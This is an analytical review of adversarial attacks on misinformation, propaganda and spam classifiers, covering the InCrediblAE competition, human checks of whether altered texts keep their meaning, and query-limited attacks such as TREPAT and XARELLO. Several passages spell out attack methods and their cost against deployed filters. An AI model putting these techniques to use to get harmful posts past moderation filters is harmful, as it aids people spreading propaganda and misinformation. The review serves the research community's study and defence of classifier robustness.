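Lewoniewski and colleagues conclude that combining several attacks made their entry more effective. Their figures support a weaker claim, because the team rarely compared a combination with the individual attacks in it.

The step from 0.78 to 0.97 comes closest to such a test. By the formula for fallback sequences, q is about 0.86, so the new steps changed about 86% of the decisions that BERT-ATTACK had failed to change. But the new ranking, the extra rounds and Genetic were all added at once, and there is no published score for the modified attack before Genetic was applied. Genetic alone changed 79% of BERT's decisions on the full fact-checking set, which includes easy texts. It is unlikely to have done better on the harder texts that remained, even with a larger population, so the new ranking and extra rounds probably account for part of the gain.

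The starting point of 0.78 is also doubtful. For BERT on fact checking, the results for the original and the modified BERT-ATTACK are identical, including the average of 145.93 queries per text. In all 14 other cases, the modified version used more queries than the original. Someone may have entered the original attack's results twice.

Nor did Lewoniewski and colleagues publish separate results for the synonym search without TextFooler, but their other figures limit how much TextFooler can have contributed. On hyperpartisan news against BERT, the sequence's successful texts had an average semantic score of 0.92. TextFooler alone averaged 0.44 there. If it did no better on the leftover articles, and if the synonym search had achieved a perfect 1 on all the others, then TextFooler's share t of the successes would satisfy

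(1 − t) · 1 + t · 0.44 = 0.92

which gives t ≈ 0.14. So TextFooler can have supplied at most about one success in seven. The same calculation for rumours (0.86 for the sequence, 0.43 for TextFooler alone) gives at most one in four. On these assumptions, most of the improvement came from replacing the first attack with a better one.

It isn't clear why the synonym search preserved meaning so much better than the older attacks. In the rumour task against BERT, the sequence left 95% of the characters unchanged and Genetic left 96%, but their semantic scores were 0.86 and 0.45. Better synonyms may explain some of the difference. The software could also contribute. One program may return the untouched parts of a thread exactly as they were while another alters spacing or punctuation, which might affect how BODEGA splits the text into sentences. Lewoniewski and colleagues tested neither explanation.

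The entry they submitted used fallback sequences less than a reader might expect from their paper's title, which includes "Combining Multiple Attack Methods". They used CLARE alone for propaganda, fact checking and COVID-19, which account for nine of the 15 combinations of domain and victim. They used the synonym search with TextFooler for news and rumours because they had no time to run CLARE there. They didn't use the sequence ending in Genetic.

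Based on their results, the average BODEGA score would have been about 0.71 with the synonym search and TextFooler in all 15 cases. Using CLARE in three domains raised the average to 0.75. The gain was largest for propaganda against RoBERTa (from 0.49 to 0.62), and there was no gain for propaganda against the BiLSTM.

They also chose their methods on the attack set itself instead of the development texts. That is legitimate for an attacker, who cares only about the texts he wants to publish. But the results slightly overstate how well the methods would work on new texts, because the best of several attacks on about 400 texts leads partly by chance.

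The missing query counts are the more serious gap. Raising the score from 0.54 to 0.66 is less impressive if the attack used 5,000 queries per text than if it used 200, and the new ranking alone multiplies the queries for each word by up to 36.

### The competition's results

Przybyła and colleagues ranked the six teams by average BODEGA score across 15 scenarios, each a combination of domain and victim. The table also shows the average number of queries per text, calculated from the published figures with each scenario weighted equally.

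| Entry | Method | BODEGA score | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | CLARE, or synonym search then TextFooler | 0.7458 | not reported |
| TextTrojaners | Beam search over word replacements and deletions | 0.7074 | 4,543 |
| TurQUaz | Genetic search over homoglyphs and split words | 0.4859 | 221 |
| Palöri | Word replacements from a masked language model | 0.4776 | 464 |
| BERT-ATTACK (reference) | Word replacements from BERT | 0.4261 | 455 |
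| MMU_NLP | Homoglyphs or replacement words | 0.3848 | 759 |
| SINAI | Homoglyphs | 0.3507 | 196 |
| DeepWordBug (reference) | Misspellings | 0.2682 | 153 |

This order rests on automatic scores alone, and human judges who read a sample of the altered texts almost reversed it.

The runner-up, the TextTrojaners' BeamAttack, is the best evidence that an attacker can do without an ensemble. It is a single attack with a broad search, and it scored within 0.04 of OpenFact. About two thirds of OpenFact's lead came from the hardened RoBERTa model, and the two were level against the BiLSTM. BeamAttack's broad search needed ten times as many queries as BERT-ATTACK. On rumours against RoBERTa, it needed 15,458 queries per thread.

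On the propaganda task, TurQUaz scored 0.68 against the BiLSTM with 96 queries per sentence, while BeamAttack scored 0.70 with 593. TurQUaz's genetic search combines several kinds of character edit, but only homoglyphs and split words proved useful. The team also used language models to paraphrase texts, pick words to change and check each other's attempts, but none of these approaches beat the genetic search.

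OpenFact had the highest score in nine scenarios and tied for it in a tenth, COVID-19 against the BiLSTM. TextTrojaners won on propaganda and news against the BiLSTM, and on fact checking against RoBERTa. SINAI ranked last overall but won on fact checking against both the BiLSTM and BERT, scoring 0.82 each time. Its homoglyphs changed 97% of BERT's decisions on fact checking but only 14% on rumours. OpenFact scored 0.80 in all three fact-checking scenarios, close behind the winner each time.

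An attacker who could pick the best of the six entries for each scenario would have averaged 0.754, less than 0.01 above OpenFact, so this adds very little once one strong entry is available. Picking the best entry for each text might add more, since homoglyphs and word replacements probably succeed on partly different texts and damage them in different ways. The organisers had the altered texts needed to calculate this, but their overview gives only averages for each team.

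### Evaluations since 2024

CheckThat! has not repeated the competition. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab* (Alam, Struß and colleagues, 2026) lists tasks on subjectivity, claim normalisation, numerical claims and scientific discourse on the web. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks on finding the sources of scientific claims, checking numerical and temporal claims, and writing complete fact-checking articles. Neither edition includes attacks on classifiers, so the evidence for OpenFact's lead comes from one competition with one set of texts.

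*DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tested combined attacks on newer systems called "decision models", which receive an instruction and a list of possible answers along with the text and return a choice. One such model can filter spam or route customer requests without separate training for each task. The main target was TypeSafe AI's model Jev. The paper used up to eight attacks that edit text, including DeepWordBug, TextFooler, SememePSO and SCPN. As in AutoAttack, it counted the combination as successful whenever at least one attack made Jev give a wrong answer.

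Lan and colleagues also checked whether the right answer had stayed the same. Two other language models answered the altered question without access to the reference answer, and a success passed the check only if both gave the reference answer. The table shows success rates before and after the check for three filtering tasks. "Best single attack" is the highest rate any one attack reached in each column.

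| Task | Texts | Best single attack: raw | Best single attack: checked | All combined: raw | All combined: checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in text messages | 97 | 83.5% | 50.5% | 83.5% | 54.6% |
| Instructions hidden in text | 89 | 92.1% | 56.2% | 95.5% | 68.5% |
| Unsafe content | 60 | 41.7% | 18.3% | 60.0% | 25.0% |

On spam, the other seven attacks added nothing to the raw success rate of Charmer, an attack that changes characters. Charmer used an average of 5,756 queries per text over four datasets, compared with 115 for DeepWordBug and 329 for TextFooler. On unsafe content, the combination did much better than any single attack, but Lan and colleagues lacked the computing power to run Charmer and SememePSO on all their data and ran neither on this task. Combining attacks seems to help most when no single attack in the pool is dominant.

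In the unsafe-content results, DeepWordBug and TextFooler each succeeded on 41.7% of the texts. If these two and the four weaker attacks had failed independently of one another, the combination would have succeeded on about 71%. It succeeded on 60%, so the attacks often succeeded on the same texts, although with only 60 texts the difference could partly be chance.

The drawback of counting a success by any method is that each additional method is another chance to ruin a text so badly that the "wrong" answer is right, or for an unstable model to change its answer. Lan and colleagues measured this instability by sending each unaltered request eight times. At least one answer was wrong for 2.1% of the spam-filtering texts and for none of the unsafe-content ones, so instability explains little of the combined attacks' success on those tasks. Ruined texts are a much bigger problem. Across all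 tasks, the combined attacks made Jev err on 69.7% of the texts it had answered correctly, but only 36.6% passed the check.

The same altered texts, sent unchanged to five other decision models, caused errors on 39% to 52% of the questions that each model had first answered correctly, or on 13% to 23% after the check. When the models had to choose from a list of answers, the unsafe-content attacks worked almost as well on the other five (50% to 56%) as on Jev (60%), but the rate for spam fell from 81% on Jev to between 22% and 56%. Attacks that rely on a long search against one model may exploit weaknesses specific to that model more than general ones. Charmer fits this explanation, since its advantage over the other attacks was much smaller on the models it had not searched against.

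## Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

OpenFact's score of 0.80 in fact checking depends on BLEURT, the program that estimates how much meaning an edit preserves. Przybyła and colleagues also had people judge 100 successful examples from each of the six InCrediblAE entries, drawn at random from the fact-checking attacks on the hardened RoBERTa model. Six of the 12 annotators came from the competing teams and six from the organisers, and one annotator from each group judged each pair of texts. The annotators saw the original and altered versions together, with the differences highlighted, and decided whether the alteration preserved the meaning, changed it, or made no sense.

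The guidelines give an example of each of the first two categories. Calling Middle-earth the "fictional background" of Tolkien's books instead of their "fictional setting" preserves the meaning. Calling Carol Danvers, a comic-book character, a fictional person instead of a real one changes it, as does replacing a year, a name or a place. When two annotators disagreed, one of the organisers also judged the pair. If all three chose different categories, the judgement with the highest stated confidence counted.

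The first two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, which measures how far they agreed beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For instance, if they would have agreed on half the pairs by chance, a kappa of 0.52 would mean they agreed on 76%. That is only moderate agreement, but the remaining disagreement is much too small to explain the differences between the teams.

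| Team | Meaning preserved | Decisions changed | Product of the two | BODEGA score | Semantic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMU_NLP | 96% | 68% | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| TurQUaz | 62% | 100% | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| SINAI | 99% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Palöri | 14% | 100% | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| OpenFact | 11% | 100% | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| TextTrojaners | 7% | 100% | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

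Przybyła and colleagues ranked the teams only by the share of altered texts that kept their meaning, which favours an attack that rarely changes the victim's decision but preserves the meaning when it does. SINAI came first, although it changed only half of the victim's decisions. Multiplying the share of preserved meaning by the share of changed decisions corrects for this, and estimates the share of all 405 texts on which the attack did both. The organisers did not report this estimate, but the published figures give about 264 texts for MMU_NLP and about 45 for OpenFact.

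The product nearly reverses the automatic ranking. TextTrojaners and OpenFact had the two highest BODEGA scores in this scenario and now come last, while MMU_NLP moves from fifth place to first. Its lead over TurQUaz is uncertain, because a share of 62% in a sample of 100 has a margin of error of almost ten percentage points. The order of the bottom three is just as uncertain, but the gap between them and the top three is not. Nobody judged the output of the two reference methods, so it is unknown whether OpenFact preserved meaning better or worse than the original BERT-ATTACK.

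### Why the automatic score missed the damage

In the table, the teams' semantic scores from BLEURT have almost no relation to the annotators' shares of preserved meaning, which suggests that BLEURT and the annotators measured different things. The rank correlation, again calculated from the table and based on only six teams, is about 0.09, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no connection.

The semantic score can be too high or too low. TextTrojaners scored 0.84 for texts that people nearly always rejected, while MMU_NLP scored 0.78 for texts that they nearly always accepted. MMU_NLP relied partly on homoglyphs, and BLEURT probably handles these characters poorly for much the same reason as the victim classifier does.

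The overrated texts mostly contain a changed fact. Przybyła and colleagues found that OpenFact's alterations replaced key details such as times and places. A claim that moves an event from 1990 to 1991 resembles the original in wording, topic and grammar, but it changes the detail a fact checker needs to verify. For the TextTrojaners' entry, they blame the way the attack chose replacement words, which depended on the surrounding text and not on the word being replaced. The attack could also delete words without adjusting the rest of the sentence, which sometimes left nonsense. TurQUaz also lost most of its points for nonsense, because a misplaced space can make a word unreadable.

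Lewoniewski and colleagues examined a sample of OpenFact's alterations themselves and came to much the same verdict as the annotators:

- About half introduced false information, as when "Teck was a professional athlete" became "Teck was a professional maid".
- About a quarter reversed the original, like the claim about the soundtrack of *Grease*.
- Another 10% lost or added information, slipped in a French word or made no sense.
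- About 15% fully preserved the meaning. One of these only changed "Stay safe" to "staying safe" in advice about returning to work.

They offer two explanations for the high automatic scores. One is that BLEURT is less sensitive than a human reader, which fits the examples, though they didn't test it separately. The other is that BODEGA averages similarity over the parts of a text, while annotators judged each text as a whole. In fact checking, for example, if an attack leaves the evidence unchanged and BLEURT gives it a score of 1, OpenFact's average of 0.82 means the claim scored only 0.64.

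Lewoniewski and colleagues also defend their entry by arguing that an alteration that ruins one sentence leaves most of a text's meaning intact, since the five attack sets contain over 13,000 sentences in 2,231 texts, or about six per text. This is a fair point about long news articles, but not about the texts that the annotators judged, in which the claim is a single sentence and the rest is evidence from Wikipedia. An author who wants to spread a story about Teck the athlete gains nothing from an accurate Wikipedia passage if his own sentence is now about a maid. Text length also varies widely between domains, and each of the 416 propaganda texts is only one sentence long.

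Where the meaning changed, the victim's new answer may have been correct, as it would be for the altered claim about Carol Danvers. The annotators didn't assign new labels, so the number of OpenFact's changed decisions that were correct is unknown. The evaluation does establish a lower figure than the published 100%. On roughly 11% of the texts, the hardened model gave different answers to the original and altered versions even though they had the same meaning, so one of the two answers must be wrong.

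### How far the result reaches

Meaning is hardest to preserve in fact checking, where a small edit can change the correct label. The organisers chose the domain for that reason. The instruction to treat every replaced name or year as a change of meaning is also strict, because it applies to the evidence as well as the claim. An attack that changed an irrelevant date in a Wikipedia passage would count as a failure even if the claim and the correct label stayed the same.

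The human ranking might differ in another domain, because a partisan article can keep its meaning through far more word replacements than a claim about a date. Across all 15 scenarios, OpenFact changed an average of 94% of decisions and SINAI 41%. If SINAI's homoglyphs preserved the meaning 99% of the time everywhere, OpenFact would have to preserve it in about 43% of its successful texts to match SINAI. That is well above its 11% in fact checking, but it seems possible for long articles and threads, where OpenFact used a synonym search and TextFooler instead of CLARE.

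The high scores for SINAI and MMU_NLP show that readers can recover the message. They don't support the stronger conclusion by Przybyła and colleagues that replacing characters with homoglyphs is imperceptible to people and can deceive the annotator's eye. The annotators saw the changes highlighted and were asked whether the meaning had survived. Someone who notices a digit "1" in place of the letter "l" will still read the word correctly and tick "preserves the meaning". The organisers acknowledge that they didn't measure whether an unprepared reader would notice the odd letter and trust the post less because of it.

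### What other readers made of word replacements

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) separates these questions in a survey of 378 adults, covering nine attacks that replace words. The attacks had altered film and business reviews of at most 50 words to defeat a small variant of BERT. Each participant first read five altered and five unaltered reviews in random order, without the originals of the altered ones. They labelled each review as positive or negative, rated its clarity, and judged whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They then compared four more altered reviews with their originals. The table gives the results for the seven attacks that also appear in earlier comparisons, one of them in a faster version.

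| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected a computer | Clarity (1–4) | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 2.88 | 1.70 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 2.64 | 1.70 |
| SememePSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 2.34 | 1.99 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| Genetic (faster version) | 84.2% | 46.5% | 3.06 | 2.67 |
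| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| None (unaltered) | 88.8% | 21.4% | 3.44 | – |

Across all nine attacks, readers gave the original label to 71.9% of the altered texts. The paper attributes the other 28.1% to the attacks. But readers also disagreed with the official label for 11.2% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of this gap.

CLARE's results are directly relevant to OpenFact, which used CLARE for all its fact-checking texts. The reviews CLARE altered were among the clearest, and readers who compared them with the originals saw added grammatical errors in only 16.4%, the lowest share of any attack. But readers recovered the original label only slightly more often than they would have by guessing, and CLARE shared the lowest rating for preserved meaning. It tends to write a good sentence with a different meaning, such as "Teck was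 a professional maid".

Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers rated TextFooler's output much higher than CLARE's, but BLEURT didn't detect this weakness in CLARE. On the fact-checking task against the hardened RoBERTa, CLARE had a semantic score of 0.82 and OpenFact's synonym search with TextFooler had 0.80, so the team had good reason to switch to CLARE. Dyrmishi and colleagues used film reviews rather than encyclopaedic claims and didn't test OpenFact's synonym search. Still, the switch may well have raised the team's BODEGA score while making the texts less useful to an author.

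Replacing more words had no measurable effect on whether readers gave the original label, but it did make texts less clear and more suspicious. The label result counts against assuming that a small edit preserves meaning, as BODEGA's character score does for short texts.

On average, Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants suspected that a computer was behind 60.3% of the altered reviews, almost three times the share for unaltered ones. That figure probably overstates how often ordinary readers would notice the changes. The questionnaire began by explaining that a program had replaced words in some texts, so participants were looking for signs of it. The researchers also sampled texts evenly across levels of alteration, up to 40% of the words, whereas attacks on longer texts often succeed by changing a much smaller share.

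### Why a replacement that fits can still be wrong

Two other works examine the replacement words themselves. In *BERT is Robust!*, crowd workers judged single-word substitutions from several attacks, with and without the surrounding sentence. For every attack, they tended to disagree that the new word preserved the meaning. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) attributes the problem partly to attacks that take a masked language model's first 48 or 50 suggestions without also requiring the words to be similar.

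Replacing words with synonyms from a dictionary can still change a text's meaning. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang, 2022) found that a large share of the replacements produced by four common substitution methods are ungrammatical or change the meaning. For example, attacks that use WordNet ignore that a word can have several senses, so they may choose a synonym for the wrong one.

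Other checks have had more favorable results for synonym substitution. *Double Perturbation* (2021) had annotators label the sentiment of texts from 100 successful attacks before and after a synonym substitution. The sentiment stayed the same for 85% of the original texts and 71% of the vulnerable variants that the attack had constructed. The paper presents this as evidence that most substitutions are harmless, although they may have changed the sentiment of the other 29% of the variants.

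The share of altered texts that keep their meaning also depends on the kind of text. For TCAB, the collection of finished attacks, Asthana and colleagues had five crowd workers rate each of 5,581 altered texts for either sentiment or toxicity on a scale from 1 to 5. They counted a toxic text's label as preserved if the median rating was above 3. For sentiment, the median had to be on the correct side of 3, or exactly 3 for tweets with a neutral label. By this rule, 67.6% of all labels were preserved. The rate was about 81% in each of the three abuse datasets and between 48% and 52% in the sentiment datasets.

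The difference makes sense, because a film review may depend on one adjective, while an abusive comment usually contains more than one sign of hostility. Abuse is also closer to what content filters handle, so studies of reviews probably underestimate how often someone evading a filter can keep their meaning. But the workers never saw the originals, so an altered insult could name a different victim or make a different accusation and still count as preserved. Asthana and colleagues themselves say this test covers a narrow aspect of meaning.

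### How many attacks survive a stricter test

The studies so far measure how often a finished attack ruins a text. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) also tested what happens when an attack may only use edits that people accept. Earlier studies had asked people whether two texts were "similar", but people may call two sentences similar because they differ by only one word, even if that word reverses the message. Morris and colleagues instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and proposed an average of at least 4 as the standard.

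TextFooler averaged 3.28 and Genetic 2.70. In one text, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's classification changed to negative, which seems entirely reasonable for the new wording.

They then used human judgements to find stricter limits for TextFooler. The cosine similarity had to be at least 0.9 between the vectors of a word and its replacement, and at least 0.98 between the encodings of the original and altered sentences. A grammar checker rejected any edit that introduced an error. With these limits, the attack met or nearly met the standard of 4 on all three datasets that people rated, but its success rate fell sharply.

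| Dataset | Meaning rating: before | Meaning rating: after | Attack success: before | Attack success: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop in attack success. When Morris and colleagues removed it and kept the other two constraints, the success rate on the short reviews rose from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the grammar check instead raised it only to 11.6%.

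Some of the successes lost in the drop of more than 70 points may have been valid, because limits this tight also reject some edits that readers would have accepted. A different attack might also find acceptable edits that TextFooler can't. Even so, a reported success rate of 85% or more is a poor measure of the attack's threat to a filter when readers on average aren't sure that the altered texts kept their meaning.

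The experiment also shows why attacks that follow different rules should not be compared directly. The TextFooler paper had reported better results than Genetic, but when Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same limits, Genetic's search succeeded slightly more often (12.0% against TextFooler's 10.6% with the strict limits, and 95.0% against 91.1% with the loose ones). TextFooler's apparent advantage had come from allowing looser replacements. OpenFact's figures have the same weakness because the team changed both its replacement rules and its search at nearly every stage.

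### Can a language model replace the human judge?

Human judgement is slow and has to be repeated for every new attack. Przybyła and colleagues used it again for TREPAT, where two linguists compared altered texts. Other researchers use large language models instead. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) has GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B assign similarity scores because older measures can miss changes in meaning. BERTScore and cosine similarity compare vectors, and antonyms occur in similar contexts, so swapping an adjective for its opposite can leave the score high. BERT also handles negation badly. The criticism applies less directly to BLEURT, whose training included contradictions, but OpenFact's negated claims suggest that such training isn't enough.

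*LBA* (2026) uses GPT-4o to measure a "consistency rate", the share of altered texts that GPT-4o still assigns to the true label. This is an automatic version of TCAB's survey, and Lan and colleagues use the same idea to check combined attacks. Such a check can catch a negative review that has become positive or a false claim that has become true. It can't show whether an abusive post still attacks the same person, and because the model doing the checking is also a classifier, it may be misled by the same edit that misled the attacked classifier.

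A study from outside this field suggests what such judges may miss. For *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) needed pairs of texts that differed in only one attribute, and used two language models to filter them. The models were given each pair in random order and not told which text had been edited. In a pilot on product reviews, they failed to detect some real changes, so Klein instead used word lists to check whether an edit had added or removed a negation or a reference to the writer.

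Klein also tolerated minor changes of meaning outside the attributes under study, so a claim that moved an event from 1990 to 1991 might pass. Asking about every name and date might give better results, but the two models agreed only poorly to moderately with each other. Even when both models had approved a pair in which an edit added or removed a negation, a further check by language models found a changed opinion, a changed fact or a broken sentence in 12% to 22% of such pairs.

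## How do attacks fare under the limits of a deployed filter?

An altered text that keeps its meaning may still be useless to its author. To get a forbidden message past a working filter, the author needs all of the following:

- The text really breaks the platform's rules.
- The filter blocked the original wording.
- The filter passes the altered wording.
- The message still reaches readers, who understand it and don't dismiss it as garbled.
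- The author succeeds before the platform stops accepting his attempts.
- The text stays online despite user reports, human moderators and updates to the filter.

BODEGA's targeted test checks whether an attack can get a correctly flagged text past the filter, assuming the dataset's labels match the platform's rules. InCrediblAE's untargeted scores don't show this even under that assumption. Both benchmarks rely mainly on automatic measures to check whether the altered text keeps its meaning, and neither limits the number of attempts or measures what happens after publication.

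Because all these conditions must hold, their rates multiply. Suppose an attack gets 80% of blocked posts through the filter, 60% of those keep their message, and half of the posts that meet both conditions survive reports and review. Then only 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 24% of the blocked posts do what their author wanted, although the attack might score 80% on a benchmark.

### What the queries cost

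Some of the strongest attacks need too many attempts to be feasible against a deployed filter. For five results from the competition overview by Przybyła and colleagues, the table below converts the average number of queries per text into days, assuming an author can submit 50 posts a day.

| Attack | Domain and victim | Decisions changed | Queries per text | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Propaganda, BERT | 36% | 27 | 0.5 |
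| TurQUaz | Fact checking, BERT | 100% | 71 | 1.4 |
| BERT-ATTACK | Hyperpartisan news, BERT | 96% | 648 | 13 |
| TextTrojaners | Hyperpartisan news, BERT | 100% | 4,328 | 87 |
| TextTrojaners | Rumours, hardened RoBERTa | 87% | 15,458 | 309 |

An attack that takes ten months is no use to someone spreading a rumour about a shooting. The attacker could divide the work among many accounts, but the platform might notice that they all submit versions of the same text. TurQUaz's method of inserting homoglyphs and splitting words takes far less work, at least on short texts.

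Nobody outside the platforms knows the real limit on posts. Przybyła and colleagues base their range of 10 to 100 posts a day on sources such as the help pages of companies that sell post-scheduling software, and those figures describe ordinary use. A platform would probably act sooner against someone who submits 50 near-copies of a blocked post.

### TREPAT, an attack for 50 queries

At the EMNLP conference in November 2025, Przybyła and colleagues presented TREPAT, an attack designed for an author with few attempts. It uses a language model to reword the text and then looks for the parts of the rewording that matter:

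1. It splits the text into sentences, and long sentences into phrases, because small language models tend to leave things out when they reword a long passage.
2. The language model suggests several rewordings of each fragment.
3. TREPAT compares each rewording with the original and breaks it down into separate changes. It uses the algorithm that computes edit distance, applied to tokens instead of characters.
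4. A beam search applies these changes to the text in different combinations and submits each version to the victim. It keeps the five versions that lower the score for the original class most, and stops when the decision changes.

In one example, the model turned "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" into "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease". TREPAT extracts three changes from this rewrite: "rise of" becomes "surge in", "is resulting in" becomes "has caused", and "discontent" becomes "unease". It can apply them alone or in any combination, which gives seven possible versions. Two of the changes replace several words at once, which BERT-ATTACK can't do.

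TREPAT discards changes that only add or delete words, since these often come from a phrase the model moved elsewhere in the sentence. It also discards any change that affects more than two thirds of a fragment or one third of the whole text. If TREPAT runs out of changes, the model rewords the best version found so far.

The choice of language model made little difference. Przybyła and colleagues tried six freely available models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and none was best in all four BODEGA domains. They chose OLMo, with 7 billion parameters, because its developers disclose the most about it. The prompt mattered slightly more. Asking for a different style worked best, with a BODEGA score of 0.18 on news compared with 0.14 for a plain request to rephrase.

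The table shows results against BERT with at most 50 queries per text. Each cell gives the share of changed decisions, followed by the BODEGA score. "Whole rewordings" is a simpler version of TREPAT that submits the model's suggestions as they are.

| Domain | Average words | BERT-ATTACK | BeamAttack | TREPAT, whole rewordings | TREPAT, separate changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 35% / 0.23 | 24% / 0.17 | 56% / 0.16 | 39% / 0.23 |
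| Fact checking | 41 | 31% / 0.23 | 10% / 0.09 | 64% / 0.38 | 44% / 0.33 |
| Rumours | 320 | 5% / 0.03 | 4% / 0.03 | 17% / 0.10 | 14% / 0.12 |
| Hyperpartisan news | 709 | 0% / 0.00 | 0% / 0.00 | 30% / 0.26 | 19% / 0.17 |

With a limit of 50 queries, BERT-ATTACK changed none of BERT's decisions on news, because ranking the words of a long article uses up the queries before the attack can replace any. When the researchers made it pick words at random instead, it changed 11% of decisions. On a propaganda sentence of 24 words, the ranking leaves about half the queries for replacements, and BERT-ATTACK ties with TREPAT.

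Whole rewordings change more decisions than separate changes in every domain, but they also damage the text more. On propaganda, their average semantic score was 0.54 and their character score 0.46, compared with 0.71 and 0.82 for separate changes. Both versions of TREPAT did better on news than on rumours, although the news articles are more than twice as long, so text length doesn't fully explain the results.

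These are untargeted results, so in principle all the articles behind the 30% on news could be harmless ones that BERT began to flag.

Across all four victims, one of TREPAT's two versions had the highest BODEGA score in 15 of 16 combinations of domain and victim. The researchers also varied the limit between 10, 50, 100 and 250 queries. Averaged over all domains and victims, both versions of TREPAT led clearly from 10 to 100 queries, and BeamAttack led only at 250. A ranking made without a query limit can therefore be a poor guide to which attack someone facing a deployed filter should try first. The comparison is somewhat unfair to BeamAttack, though. The researchers ran it with the smallest settings its developers had considered but didn't redesign it for short searches, and they expect better tuning would help.

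### How readers compared TREPAT with older attacks

Two linguists then compared TREPAT's altered texts with those of the best older attack for each domain and victim. They saw the original and both altered versions, without knowing which attack had produced each, and chose the version that better preserved the meaning and the version that sounded more natural. The table gives the share of clear choices that favoured TREPAT.

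| Domain | Pairs | Better meaning | More natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 165 | 64% | 53% |
| Fact checking | 100 | 66% | 40% |
| Rumours | 41 | 69% | 52% |
| Hyperpartisan news | 44 | 75% | 59% |

TREPAT's lead in preserving meaning is consistent, but the figure for news is based on 44 pairs and has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The result for naturalness is close to a draw. The linguists also often disagreed. When both made a clear choice, they chose the same version 75% of the time for meaning and 63% for naturalness, compared with 50% by chance.

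TREPAT has the advantage because its edits damage the text less. For example, it changed "verified facts" to "confirmed data", and most readers would hardly notice the difference. BERT-ATTACK replaced the newspaper name "Guardian" with "forward", which ruined the sentence. TREPAT's typical faults are repeated words and invented details. The language models also replace crude or offensive wording with euphemisms, which rarely suit propaganda.

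The comparison is limited evidence about evasion because it covers only texts on which both attacks succeeded, which are probably the easier ones. It also shows only which version was better, so an attack could preserve meaning better than InCrediblAE's word replacements and still produce mostly unusable texts.

### XARELLO, an attack that learns its victim

TREPAT attacks each text without using results from earlier attacks. An organisation that posts propaganda every day could instead remember which edits worked before. Przybyła and colleagues built XARELLO to imitate such an attacker, and cite Russia's Internet Research Agency as an example.

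XARELLO works in two phases. In the adaptation phase, it runs practice attacks on a separate set of texts and trains a neural network to predict how much each possible replacement will help. With 20 candidate words for each of up to 512 tokens, a long text can have more than 10,000 possible replacements. In the attack phase, the network no longer learns, and XARELLO repeatedly makes the replacement with the highest predicted value and checks the victim's output. It first makes ten attempts of up to five replacements each, restarting from the original text every time, and then makes fewer, longer attempts.

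The results below are for untargeted attacks on BERT. Each cell gives the average number of queries per text, followed by the share of changed decisions.

| Domain | BERT-ATTACK | XARELLO without adaptation | XARELLO after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 80 / 70% | 90 / 77% | 30 / 96% |
| Fact checking | 147 / 77% | 74 / 86% | 7 / over 99% |
| Rumours | 774 / 44% | 764 / 33% | 632 / 44% |
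| Hyperpartisan news | 648 / 96% | 600 / 56% | 564 / 58% |

On fact checking, adaptation cut the number of queries to a tenth, a number an ordinary user might send in a few minutes. Adaptation hardly helped on long texts. During practice, XARELLO is limited to five replacements per attempt, too few to change most decisions on an article, so it seldom has a successful attack to learn from.

These counts leave out the adaptation phase. For fact checking, XARELLO went through 3,200 practice texts up to 20 times and made five attempts on each, with one to five replacements per attempt. If every replacement takes one query, all 20 passes need between 320,000 and 1.6 million queries. After adaptation, XARELLO uses about 139 fewer queries per text than BERT-ATTACK, so it would have to attack some 2,300 to 11,500 texts to make up for the practice queries. At 50 posts a day, a single account would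 need more than 17 years to complete the practice.

A large operation could share the work among accounts or practise on a surrogate model. It would also need the platform to leave its filter unchanged for long enough. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that XARELLO's usefulness depends on how often a platform updates its model, but they didn't test it against an updated one.

It is also unclear whether readers would accept the altered sentences. The researchers examined 67 propaganda sentences that XARELLO had got past BERT and found that the attack relied heavily on replacing parts of words. Some of the altered words, such as "hypoclipically" for "hypocritically", look enough like the originals that a hurried reader could miss the change. Other replacements left the sentence ungrammatical.

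### When the filter returns only a decision

TREPAT, XARELLO and nearly all the attacks in BODEGA use the victim classifier's score, but a user whose post disappears normally learns only that the platform rejected it. *Toward a Safer Web* (2025), a paper on defending misinformation detectors, criticises many attacks for assuming access to scores and for ignoring query limits and the price of paid services. It calls for attacks that need only a yes-or-no answer and very few attempts, and it proposes translating or summarising a claim, or recasting it as a multiple-choice question. Przybyła and colleagues kept TREPAT reliant on the score so that the operator of a filter can use it for testing while an outsider can't easily use it against a platform.

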